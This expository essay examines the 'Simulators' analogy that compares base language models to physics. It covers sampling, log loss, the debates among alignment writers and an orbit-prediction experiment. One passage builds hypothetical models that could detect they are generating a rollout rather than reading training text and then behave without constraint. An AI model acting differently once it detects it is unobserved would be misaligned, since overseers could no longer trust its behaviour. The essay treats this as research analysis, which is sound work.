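# The physics-engine analogy for pretrained language models and its limits

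## What a base model is and where the comparison with physics comes from

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The physics analogy compares such a model, in its raw form, to the laws of physics, and the text it produces to the things those laws govern. Gravity acts the same way on a dropped cup and a falling climber. Similarly, the model applies the same fixed rule whether it is continuing a love letter, a court transcript or a quarrel between two characters, word by word. The best-known version of the analogy appears in "Simulators", a 2022 essay by the writer known as janus, and people who work on AI safety have argued over the idea since. Whether the analogy is a good one depends on what such a model computes.

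### Tokens, probabilities and the loop

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. Its input is a sequence of tokens called the context, and the context window is the maximum length of that sequence. Its output gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model produces only these probabilities, so generating text requires a loop. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a loop that samples one token from the probabilities, appends it to the prompt (the text the user started with), and uses the result as the next input. Text generated this way is called a rollout.

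Suppose the prompt is "The kettle began to", each word counts as one token, and the model gives "whistle" a probability of 0.55, "boil" 0.25 and "steam" 0.08, with the remaining 0.12 spread over all other tokens (the numbers are invented). A random number between 0 and 1 then picks the next token. A number below 0.55 gives "whistle", one from 0.55 to 0.80 gives "boil", and the other tokens have their own ranges above that. If the number is 0.61, the context becomes "The kettle began to boil", and the model computes new probabilities: 0.35 for a comma, 0.30 for a full stop, 0.15 for "and" and 0.08 for "over". If the second number is 0.83, the next token is "over", and a wet stove, which was an unlikely topic two steps earlier, is now a likely one. If the first number had been 0.2, the first token would have been "whistle", and the text might never have mentioned a wet stove.

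Real lists of next-token probabilities are often more lopsided than these. Reynolds and McDonell, who built a tool for writing fiction with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, report that the model often puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token where a passage has essentially one right continuation. Elsewhere it spreads the probability over many tokens. A rollout is therefore almost predictable for a while, then reaches a point where it could continue in several ways.

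The probabilities come from training. A new network starts with random numbers, called parameters, so the probabilities it produces are useless. The developers then run it over an enormous quantity of existing text, and it predicts each token from the ones before it. In the sentence "The kettle began to whistle", it makes four predictions, starting with "kettle" from "The" and "began" from "The kettle". The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave "whistle" a probability of 0.55, the loss is −ln 0.55, or about 0.60. At 0.08 the loss is 2.53, and at one in a thousand it is 6.91. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Because confident mistakes produce such large losses, a model does best on average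 by spreading its probability where the text could continue in several ways.

During pretraining, the model never continues its own text. It predicts each token from text that a person or some other source wrote, and the penalty for each prediction depends on that token only.

A model with only this training is a base model. The assistants that most people know have also gone through post-training, which is any later training that turns a base model into something that answers questions and follows instructions. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human raters score answers and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls that before this became standard, he gave a language model only the command to write a poem about trees, and it did so badly. This makes sense because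 a base model continues documents, and the line "write a poem about trees" could be followed by a poem or by the next item in a list of school assignments.

The physics analogy is a claim about base models. Alexander came to think that it still holds after post-training, and that ChatGPT is a simulator that now plays only one character, the helpful assistant. This further claim is more doubtful, because post-training rewards the model for the qualities of its answers and no longer only for predicting text written by others.

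### How physics came into it

In July 2020, soon after the release of GPT-3, Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues gave their first reactions to the model in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind at New York University and one of the nine contributors, thought that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent, since it seemed to have no goals or preferences beyond completing text. He compared it to a chameleon, and then to "an engine that can be used under the hood to drive many agents". If so, he added, perhaps the systems it drives are the ones to assess for agency and consciousness.

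Chalmers is referring to a car engine, and his remark doesn't involve physics, but it makes the distinction on which the later analogy rests, between the underlying thing and the many things it drives. Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, illustrated the same distinction in the same collection. If GPT-3 is prompted with a greeting from Sarah, who likes science, it continues as Sarah and speaks well of science. If the prompt instead introduces Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, it continues as Bob and disparages science. Askell attributed this to the training data, which many different people had written.

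Reynolds and McDonell made the first comparison with physics proper. Because the sampling step is random, two runs from the same prompt usually diverge. Keeping both continuations and extending each in several ways produces a branching tree of stories. Reynolds and McDonell likened this tree to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett. In that interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch.

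This comparison involves less quantum mechanics than it seems to. Quantum branches have amplitudes, which can reinforce or cancel one another before the branches separate, and this interference is what distinguishes quantum mechanics from a game of dice. The probabilities in a tree of tokens never cancel. They multiply along a branch (in the kettle example, "boil over" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.08, or 0.02) and add up across branches, as they would for dice. The other branches of a story also don't exist until someone computes them. The comparison is still useful for describing a rule that fixes the odds at each step and leaves the outcome open.

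Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that a prompt does not determine everything about the scene it describes, which has complicated the analogy ever since. If a story includes a mysterious mentor, some continuations will reveal a good man and others a villain, and these are two different situations that fit the same words. Reynolds and McDonell called this interpretational multiplicity, to distinguish it from dynamic multiplicity, in which one situation has several possible futures. The laws of physics act on the world as it is, so only dynamic multiplicity arises in physics.

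"Simulators" appeared in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT, and tried to classify GPT. Writers on AI safety had long sorted imagined systems into agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders, and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that GPT fits none of these categories. In his summary on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander grants that GPT could be called a genie, but only in the sense that physics is a genie for someone whose one wish is that systems evolve according to physical law.

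Janus proposed the name "simulator" for the rule that evolves the text. Any character or process that appears in the text is a "simulacrum". Janus compared GPT's relation to a piece of its text with the relation of quantum physics to a person taking a test, and of the transition rules of Conway's Game of Life to a glider.

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised, runs on a grid of square cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally, so it appears to move across the grid. This movement follows from applying the rule to each cell and its eight neighbours, though the rule contains nothing about gliders.

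The comparison with the Game of Life shows clearly how a lasting, moving pattern can arise from a rule that doesn't refer to it, but the game has no randomness. The comparison with quantum physics adds probability.

janus announced that the next post would be "all about the physics analogy", and left at least one known mismatch for it to deal with. What a person knows about chemistry is a fact about that person's brain, which is one of the things that physics acts on. The laws themselves know no chemistry. With GPT the line is harder to draw, since a good deal of the chemistry has to sit in the network. The promised post seems never to have appeared. In a later review of the essay janus wrote of lacking the motivation to publish much more in this vein, and named a more precise account of the analogy, and of where it fails, among the work still to be done.

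Members of a seminar on janus's theory took up the job and published their notes as the *Simulator seminar sequence*, which aimed to find the theory's central structures and open problems. Their note "Semiotic physics" (semiotics is the study of signs), which Jan K published on 3 January 2023, is the closest thing to the missing post. It borrows its vocabulary from the mathematics of dynamical systems, with tokens as states and sequences of tokens as trajectories, and applies it to a small experiment. Jan K had ada, one of OpenAI's smaller models, simulate coin flips by setting the probability of every token except "0" and "1" to zero. The simulated coin was unfair and strongly favoured sequences that end in tails. Unlike a physical coin's flips, its flips also depended on earlier results. Once the same result had come up four or five times in a row, the model kept predicting that result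 with high probability.

The note is exploratory and should not be relied on heavily. A language model drafted parts of it from summaries of a seminar session, and readers soon pointed out that both of its mathematical propositions were wrong as first stated, so it was revised in February. But Jan K openly acknowledged one large difference from real physics. The Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, is a fairly simple rule that acts on an immense state, while a language model applies a huge, complicated function to a state that is tiny by comparison.

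### Laws and engines

The phrase "physics engine" conflates a law of physics with a program that approximates it. A law of physics is a rule that connects how things are now with how they will be, or with the odds of each possible outcome. Newton's law of gravitation needs no computer and has no rounding errors. A physics engine is a program, such as the part of a video game that makes crates topple when a car hits them. It divides time into short steps, computes an approximation to the law at each one, and stops when the player switches off the console. It can also make errors that are not in the law. For example, a fast bullet may pass through a thin wall because it is in front of the wall at one step and behind it at the next.

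A language model involves both a rule and an engine. The rule is the function from contexts to probabilities, and the engine is the computer that evaluates it, together with the loop that samples a token and appends it to the context. janus draws this distinction in a later remark in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*: "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!" Without the loop, the model produces one list of probabilities for the next token and generates no text.

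In the analogy, the simulated world is the text, which advances one step with each token, in a loop that runs outside the network. The "physics" has nothing to do with atoms, and a base model will continue a duel between wizards as readily as an engineer's report on a bridge. Many of the disputes over "Simulators" came from a different reading, that the network contains a second engine, which models the author at a desk and runs that scene forward to find the next word. The analogy doesn't require such an engine, and how the network arrives at its probabilities is a separate question for experiments.

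A trained network approximates how people write, sometimes poorly, but it describes its own rollouts exactly, because every token in them was drawn from its lists of next-token probabilities. Similarly, a video game with gravity set slightly too strong is wrong about the Earth, but objects in the game follow that gravity exactly. The claim that training recovers a law treats the network like a physics engine, as an approximation to something outside it, while the claim that one rule moves every character in a story is about rollouts, where the network's rule holds exactly.

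| Physics | Game of Life | Base model | Law or engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Rule for live and dead cells | Trained network, as a function from context to probabilities | Law |
| State of the world | Pattern on the grid | Text so far | Both |
| Time step | One update of the grid | One token | Engine |
| Object | Glider | Character, or any other simulacrum | Law |
| Initial condition | Starting pattern | Prompt | Both |
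| Chance outcome of a measurement | None | Token that the loop samples | Law for the odds, engine for the draw |

The physics engine introduces the time step, since the familiar laws of physics treat time as continuous. Text, like the Game of Life, is itself discrete, so there are no smaller changes between one token and the next.

The analogy combines four claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that a single rule produces every rollout, whatever the text is about. This is close to true by definition, since the parameters stay fixed while the loop runs, but its consequences are interesting. The second is that training recovers the rule, because a low enough log loss forces the network towards whatever process generated the training text. Whether this is true depends partly on mathematics and partly on how far real networks and data fall short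 of the ideal. The third is that the rule is indifferent, meaning it has no preference about which character wins an argument or whether the scene continues. Any consistent bias in the rollouts that the training text doesn't explain would be evidence against this. The fourth is that the rule is lawlike, meaning that a regularity found in one context holds in others, so a model that has learned a fact or an inference in one setting can use it in the next. This claim is the most open to challenge.

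## Text generation as the repeated application of one rule

"Semiotic physics", Jan K's note from the seminar on janus's theory, formalizes the claim that one rule produces every rollout. It distinguishes three steps that people tend to merge when they talk about what a model "wrote": computing the probabilities for the next token, drawing a token at random from them, and adding that token to the text.

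### The rule, the draw and the step

Let T be the model's vocabulary and let s be any finite sequence of tokens from it. The transition rule, θ, takes s and returns a probability for each token in T. None of these probabilities is negative, and they add up to 1. The sampling procedure, φ, picks one token, φ(s), from those with a probability above zero. The evolution operator, ψ, appends that token to the text:

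ψ(s) = s φ(s)

Applying ψ to the result adds another token, and repeated applications produce a rollout. Here θ denotes only the network, and ψ denotes one full step of the generation loop.

In principle, θ is a table with a row for every possible context. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens, which Jan K estimates allows about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ different contexts. Nobody could store such a table, so the network computes each row when the loop reaches that context.

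A toy model with three tokens, "sun", "rain" and "fog", is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the prompt is "sun" and the loop runs three times. As before, a random number determines each draw, with the ranges in the order "sun", "rain", "fog". All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Text so far | sun | rain | fog | Random number | Token drawn | Probability of the continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
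| 1 | sun | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.72 | rain | 0.3 |
| 2 | sun rain | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.44 | rain | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 |
| 3 | sun rain rain | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.95 | fog | 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015 |

The text ends in "rain" at both step 2 and step 3, yet the probabilities are different. The rule is the same at both steps, but its input differs because θ depends on the whole text so far. This is why several of Jan K's readers wanted to call the text the state, whereas the note calls the single token the state.

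The last column multiplies the step probabilities, as in the kettle example. For a text of n tokens:

P(s₁ s₂ … sₙ) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | s₁ … sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is one entry from one row of θ. Three steps allow 27 continuations of "sun", and their probabilities add up to 1. If the third random number had been 0.5, the continuation would have been "rain rain rain", with a probability of 0.12. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log losses for the three tokens in the table (1.20, 0.69 and 2.30) add up to 4.20, which is −ln 0.015. A model with a low total log loss on a text therefore gives the whole text a high probability.

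Any particular long text is very improbable. If θ never gives a token a probability above 0.99, a given text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, and this limit falls towards zero as the text grows. Jan K's first proposition is the general version of this result. It originally lacked the condition that the probabilities stay below some fixed number less than 1. Readers pointed out that the proposition fails without this condition, because a model could become ever more likely to repeat itself. For example, if the probability of another "0" after n zeros in a row is 1 − 1/n², a text that has reached two zeros has an even chance of continuing with zeros forever.

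An outcome can be likely even when every text that leads to it is rare. A detective story may be almost certain to end with an arrest, though any particular wording of the arrest is very unlikely. Physicists rely on the same fact when they predict the pressure of a gas without predicting where each molecule will be. Jan K's second proposition, even in its revised version, wrongly claims that for long texts, the total probability of going from one token to another in a given number of steps shrinks at the same rate as the probability of the single most likely route. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time is a counterexample. The probability that a run of tosses begins and ends with heads is 0.36, whether the run has 100 tosses or 1,000. The most likely such run of 100 tosses, all heads, has a probability of less than one in 10²², and longer runs are even less likely. The proof fails because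 it does not account for how fast the number of routes grows.

### Chance in the loop and chance in physics

Newton's laws and the Game of Life are deterministic, so each starting state leads to only one future. But radioactive decay follows a stochastic law. A carbon-14 atom has a chance of about 1 in 8,300 of decaying in any given year, however old it is, and the law gives no way to tell which atoms will decay first.

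The loop that generates text also follows a stochastic law, but all the randomness comes from φ. The network gives the same list of probabilities for the same context, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Users can usually change φ, whereas nobody can remove the chance from radioactive decay. If φ always picks the most probable token, the loop becomes deterministic, and the toy model's first token after "sun" is always another "sun".

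One run is seldom enough to refute a stochastic law, so a test has to use frequencies. Out of 1,000 rollouts from the prompt "sun", about 300 should continue with "rain". One can also calculate, without sampling, how the probability spreads over all possible texts, of which there are three after one step, nine after two and 27 after three. This distribution changes deterministically. Until a measurement is made, so does the wave function of a quantum system, which gives the probability of every measurement result.

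janus drew a comparison along these lines in an unpublished text, which the writer metasemi quotes in a companion note to Jan K's. GPT corresponds to an operator that carries a system forward in time with some randomness. Sampling a token corresponds to the collapse of the wave function, in which a measurement gives one definite result. The finished text corresponds to one branch of Everett's many worlds.

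Interference, which a tree of tokens lacks, can occur when two routes lead to the same result. In quantum mechanics, each route has an amplitude, which can be negative, and the probability of the result is the square of the sum of the amplitudes. Suppose a photon can reach a detector by two paths, with amplitudes of ½ and −½. It arrives a quarter of the time if either path is blocked, but never if both are open, because the amplitudes cancel. In the toy model, three routes lead to "fog" as the second token after the prompt. The route through "rain" contributes 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, to the total probability, and the others can only add to that, because probabilities can't be negative.

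The two cases also differ in whether the timing of the draws affects the odds. A program could draw a token at every step, or calculate the probabilities of all 27 continuations and draw once at the end, and the odds would be the same. But measuring the photon halfway, to find out which path it took, destroys the cancellation and changes how often it arrives. Any lasting record of the path has this effect, and a text is a complete record of the draws that produced it, so two different texts could not interfere even if amplitudes replaced probabilities. A tree of texts resembles Everett's branches only after the branches have separated, when they already behave like ordinary probabilities.

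### Is the simulation in the text or in the network?

The formal version does not specify what happens inside the network θ. On the outside reading of "Simulators", janus claimed that the changing text is the simulation and the network is its law, and made no claim about the network's internals. On the inside reading, the network contains a second engine, a model of the world or of an author that runs forward to find the next token.

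Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, defended the outside reading. He thought it was a mistake to imagine that GPT predicts what someone will type by representing the physical state of the Earth and stepping it forward. Joe Collman agreed that the process inside the network that produces one token is very unlikely to simulate anything. He thought it was loosely correct to call GPT a simulator, since one could say the same of the laws of physics, but wrong to call it a simulation. He preferred to say that GPT currently produces simulations, because "GPT is a simulator" suggests that people understand the network's internals better than they do.

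Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum that hosted much of this debate, rejected the essay's core thesis in a review. He defined a simulator as something that predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that rule repeatedly until it reaches the time in question. He doubted that GPT finds its next token this way, and his main example involves a hash.

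A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. With a standard function such as SHA-256, a computer can do this almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to get from the string back to the original text. Suppose a web page shows a hash followed by the original text. The person who made the page started with the text, computed the hash and pasted it before the text. A language model receives them in the order on the page, so it has to predict the text from the hash. Simulating the author doesn't help much, because the author began by choosing the text, which is what the model has to predict. The model could only try possible texts, hash each one and look for a match, which is hopeless unless the text is short or easy to guess.

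Habryka took the point from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which has a similar example with prime numbers. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as 8,633, 89 and 97. A model that predicts the list has to factor each product, although the person who made it only had to multiply. Yudkowsky concluded that predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. This counts against an inference Habryka had seen people draw from "Simulators", that language models could never outperform humans because they only simulate them. He noted that models had already outperformed humans on some of the tasks in question.

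The hash is good evidence for Yudkowsky's conclusion about what the training task requires, but weaker evidence about how networks work inside. No known method can recover a long, unpredictable text from a strong hash, so a network that simulates authors and a network that does something else would both fail. Habryka's other examples, difficult arithmetic and obscure questions of geography, are better evidence about the inner workings because models often get them right. It seems more natural that a network looks up a capital city than that it imagines a person remembering one. But this is a judgement of plausibility, and Habryka didn't cite any measurements of a network's internals.

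The example is consistent with the outside reading. If a base model had to write such a page from scratch, it would produce a random-looking string followed by a sentence that almost certainly doesn't match it. Every token would still follow θ, but θ would be a poor match for the process that produces real web pages.

Habryka also pointed out that imitation needn't involve simulation even in humans. An actor who plays a historical figure thinks about the period and notices which scenes will be hard to play. The actor may solve a problem with knowledge that the character lacks, then adapt the solution into something the character could have thought of. A network that imitates many writers may likewise do a lot of work that matches nothing in the writers' minds.

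One commenter thought the argument came from a confusion over words, and used weather forecasting to explain it. The traditional programs of national weather services divide the atmosphere into many cells and calculate how they affect one another. GraphCast, a system from Google DeepMind, forecasts with far less computation by using regularities learned from past weather records. The commenter called the traditional method emulation and GraphCast's method simulation, and argued that janus was only claiming that language models resemble GraphCast. Most people use the words differently, since a program that divides the atmosphere into cells is a standard example of a simulation. The comparison is still useful, and it is also a reminder that learned regularities can fail when conditions change, as GraphCast's might in a warming climate.

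GraphCast is closer to a language model than the commenter mentioned. It predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, then uses that prediction as input for the next six-hour step, repeating this for up to ten days. The forecast moves forward in time, but GraphCast doesn't solve the equations for moving air within each step. On the outside reading, a language model's rollout works the same way.

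Taken literally, the inside reading requires a great deal of computation. Jan K considered a model that predicts text by solving the Schrödinger equation. The equation needs a quantum state as its input, but the model has only a piece of text. It would have to consider every physical situation that could have produced the text, simulate each one forward, and average the results, weighted by how likely each situation was. A cruder model of an author would need much less computation, and the hash example doesn't rule out that networks contain some models of this kind.

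metasemi argued that the outside reading would hold even if a network did simulate the physical world in full. Imagine a large collection of writing that came either from a person or from such a network, with no way to tell which. Physics would ultimately explain every word in both cases, but nobody explains a novel by solving equations for the novelist's atoms. The useful explanation refers to meanings, characters and plots, and it would be equally useful for the network's text. The two readings are therefore compatible.

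### Does the outside reading predict anything?

Habryka objected that if the claim is only that a rule turns each text into a slightly longer one, then almost any system that feeds its output back into itself is a simulator. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations of the game, one position at a time, so it also moves from one state to the next. Habryka did not see how calling it a simulator would help anyone predict its moves.

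He is right if we consider only the formal definitions. θ can be any function from texts to probabilities, so a coin satisfies the definition as well as GPT does. The toy model with three tokens, which can only list weather, also satisfies it.

Steiner's reply added that a model trained to predict text learns how its training data tends to continue, and because that data came from many kinds of writer, the model's behaviour depends heavily on how the text begins. Steiner called this configurability and pointed out that AlphaZero lacks it. If someone gave AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, it would play the moves it rates most highly, as it does from any position, rather than continue like Carlsen. The difference comes from training, which penalises a base model for giving a low probability to the move a player actually made, even a beginner's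 blunder, but pushes AlphaZero away from blunders.

A base model may state a fact correctly after one prompt and get it wrong after another, because some writers know the fact and others don't. Steiner concluded that there is no neutral way to test whether GPT knows something, since every prompt starts a particular kind of text. AlphaZero's training, by contrast, tends to remove this inconsistency.

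This reply answers the charge of triviality, but its predictions come from the training task and the variety of the training text, not from the bare idea of a rule applied repeatedly. For this reason, Beth Barnes, a researcher who evaluates AI systems, doubted that the simulator framing adds much to saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data. She thought it more important to consider what exactly that data contains. When ryan_greenblatt (2023) criticised the framing in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that he basically agreed, and that he and his co-authors had used the word "predictor" in their own work for similar reasons. Steiner conceded much of this. He claimed that the words "simulator" and "simulacrum" pack several ideas together and make them easier to think with, but not that they are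 more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction. janus later described the essay as mostly obvious and uncontroversial, and thought that people who found its claims controversial had mostly misread it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, offered a testable rule of thumb for predicting what a base model will do, which is to work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far and then what that process would write next. If the context is a forum post full of spelling mistakes that asks how to fix a boiler, the next lines would most likely come from another forum user, so the rule predicts an informal reply that may well be wrong, even if the training data included the boiler's manual. Shah considered the rule a good first approximation but knew that it is false if taken literally. For example, a person who lists products of large primes next to their factors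 would get the factors right, but the model won't.

Habryka replied that this only restates the training task. One could equally say that AlphaZero will play whichever move is most likely to win, which is true but almost useless for predicting the move. Shah mostly agreed that his point was obvious. But his advice is easier to use, because most readers can guess roughly how a forum user would reply, whereas finding the best move in a chess position requires a player about as strong as AlphaZero.

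Habryka's other objection was that language models have more knowledge than any living person, so no real-world process could have produced the text they write. Shah answered that he was talking only about base models, and that his rule makes a surprising prediction about their broad knowledge. A base model may have learned both how rap lyrics work and how to weigh medical evidence, but few people who write rap also weigh evidence carefully. Shah's example was a well-reasoned rap about the benefits of blood donation. He thought it was hard to get one from a base model, even though the model has the knowledge, unless the prompt first suggests that the author is one of those few people. He was reporting his experience and cited no experiment, but the prediction can be tested. If a base model wrote a well-reasoned rap just as readily without such a prompt, Shah's rule would have failed in a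 case where it is more specific than "the model predicts text".

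## Whether training on prediction recovers the rule behind the text

Shah's rule of thumb assumes that a base model has learned how real text continues. janus argued for this assumption in the "Solving for physics" section of "Simulators". Physicists learn laws from trajectories, which are records of how a system, such as a thrown stone or an orbiting moon, started and what it did next. Each trajectory is evidence about the law that produced it. With unlimited trajectories from every possible starting condition, one could count how often each outcome follows each condition, and the table of counts would contain the law. If the trajectories have regularities, a compact formula can replace the table.

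janus applied this to text. Each document is a trajectory. Log loss is lowest, on average, for a model whose probabilities match the true ones, so training pushes the network towards the rule that generated the documents. As the match improves, the model's rollouts become harder to tell from real text by any statistical test.

Human writing has no known law like Newton's, so the "true rule" here means the frequency with which each token follows each context in the population of documents from which the training text was sampled.

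### Why log loss rewards accurate probabilities

Suppose that after a certain context, "rain" comes next 70% of the time and "sun" 30%. If a model gives "rain" a probability of q, its average loss is:

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

| Probability given to "rain" | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

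The minimum is at q = 0.7, the true frequency. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack it. If the penalty were 1 minus the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the average would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so training would produce a model that is always certain of rain.

To see why log loss works in general, split the average into two parts:

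L(q) = [−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3] + [0.7 ln(0.7/q) + 0.3 ln(0.3/(1 − q))]

The first bracket is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is. It equals 0.611 here, and no model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 implies that minus the divergence is at most (q − 0.7) + (1 − q − 0.3) = 0. The divergence is zero only when q = 0.7. The same steps work for a vocabulary of any size, so the expected loss is always entropy plus divergence.

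The divergences for single tokens also add up over a text. If a model has zero divergence in every context that occurs in real documents, it gives every document its true probability, and its rollouts have the same distribution as the documents. Janus's conclusion can therefore be proved in this ideal case.

Real training falls short of the ideal in ways that the proof doesn't cover. Developers can measure the loss but not how much of it is entropy and how much is divergence. A loss of 2.0 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) could be 1.99 of entropy and 0.01 of divergence, or 1.5 and 0.5. The training set is also finite, and most contexts longer than a few sentences occur in it only once, so counting would give a probability of 1 to whatever came next. Memorizing the training set like this would minimize the training loss but be useless on new text. Networks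 do better because their design and training favour some predictions for unseen contexts over others. This tendency is called an inductive bias, and log loss doesn't determine what it is.

### Hidden causes and rival rules

janus raised two difficulties without resolving them. One is that text leaves out much of what caused it. Whether a weather diary says "rain" tomorrow depends on air pressure over the ocean, which the diarist never wrote down. The best possible predictor of the diary averages over all the states of the atmosphere that fit the entries so far. It has the right frequencies for diaries, but it may contain very little meteorology. With most writing, the missing causes include the author, whom a model can only infer.

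Bereska and Gavves (2023), in *Taming Simulators*, state a stronger version of the claim, the "Simulator Hypothesis", on which a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate the causal processes that created it. The mathematics of log loss doesn't support this. A file of random 0s and 1s could come from either a fair coin or a Geiger counter adjusted to give each digit half the time. The best predictor gives each digit a probability of 0.5 in both cases, and nothing in it corresponds to a coin or a Geiger counter. Training on prediction rewards a model for distinguishing causes only when they leave different traces in the text. In their own example of a human conversation, Bereska and Gavves claim only that the model "may need to" simulate the speakers' thinking.

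The other difficulty is that many rules can fit the same data and disagree elsewhere. For a steel ball that falls one metre, a law with air resistance and a law without it agree to within ordinary measurement error. For a ball that falls from an aeroplane, they give very different speeds. One drop from the aeroplane would distinguish the laws far better than a thousand more one-metre drops. janus's thought experiment avoids the problem by supplying trajectories from every possible condition, which no collection of text does. Log loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so a model can assign any probabilities without penalty in a context that never occurs.

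### How a good predictor can generate bad text

ryan_greenblatt used this freedom to construct a model that predicts well and generates badly. Take an existing language model and add a token that never appears in the training text. Give it a probability of 1% at every step, and multiply all the other probabilities by 0.99. On real text, each correct token now gets 0.99 times its former probability, so the loss rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token.

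In a rollout, the loop has a 1% chance of drawing the new token at each step. The probability of avoiding it for 1,000 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so 99.996% of rollouts of that length contain a token that no real document contains. Training never penalizes what the model does after this token. In ryan_greenblatt's version the model repeats the token forever, but any other behavior there would give the same loss.

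The increase in loss looks small because it is an average per token. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to about 10 nats, so the altered model gives a real document of that length about 1/23,000 of the probability the original model gives it. The same fraction of 1,000-token rollouts do not contain the new token, since both figures are 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰.

The problem shrinks as the loss improves. For 99% of 1,000-token rollouts to avoid the token, its probability has to be about 0.00001 per step, which adds about 0.00001 nats per token to the loss. But with any fixed probability above zero, the token will almost certainly appear in a long enough rollout. Only exactly optimal loss removes the problem at every length, as ryan_greenblatt acknowledges.

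Pinsker's inequality limits how far a model's rollouts can differ from real texts. If the model's loss over a whole text exceeds the best possible loss by an average of D nats, the probability of any outcome differs between rollouts and real texts by at most √(D/2). This limit is about 7 percentage points when D is 0.01, but it is above 100 when D is 10 and so guarantees nothing. Because D is the total excess over a text, a fixed excess per token guarantees less as the text gets longer.

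The 1% token raises the loss, so further training would tend to remove it. ryan_greenblatt also describes a case in which bad behaviour does not raise the loss. Every document begins with 30 tokens that are a hash of the next 30, which are random. As with Habryka's web page, a model that generates such a document will almost certainly produce 30 tokens that don't match the hash. By the 61st token, however, the network could compute the hash and detect that the text is a rollout and not a real document. A mismatch never occurs in training, so the loss does not constrain what the network does after finding one.

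A perfect predictor would work out the random tokens from the hash, and its rollouts would be correct. The theorem still holds, but no real model can meet its condition. Developers also can't fix this by lowering the loss, because even the lowest loss any practical method can reach would leave the model's behaviour after a mismatch just as unconstrained.

Both models are constructions, and neither shows that ordinary training produces anything like them. In 2023, ryan_greenblatt pointed out that rollouts from real models can fall into repetitive loops even when tokens are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities. Such loops are extremely rare in human writing. He wasn't confident that a gap between prediction and generation was the cause. He also saw little point in studying the limit of perfect prediction, because he expected AI to transform the world long before any model came close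 to that limit.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Nobody knows the true rule behind human writing, so nobody can compare it with what a model learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a subject where the rule is known. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, one token per bin, and trained a transformer (the type of network used in GPT) with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of this data to predict the next token.

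On solar systems outside the training data, the network's next-step forecasts had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that from assuming the planet stays where it is. When the network ran on its own output for 100 steps, the error was still roughly 1,000 times smaller.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had acquired Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They trained the network further to output the force on a planet, giving it the correct force at only 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits. A network that already used something like Newton's law should need few examples to predict the force at the other points, but this one got the size or direction of many forces wrong.

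They repeated the test with the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems. To find what law the network's answers followed, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Five samples of the answers gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), so distance had no effect. For comparison, they tested a very simple method that copies from the two most similar known cases, and gave it the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its answers found Newton's law in all five samples, so the test could be passed.

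One objection is that the network could predict the orbits without learning Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull of the planets on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse. Johannes Kepler's geometric rules, which predate Newton's law by decades, predict such orbits just as well as a calculation with forces. As with the falling ball, both sets of rules fit the data. Their predictions would differ if a second massive planet disturbed the orbit, but the training data contained no such case.

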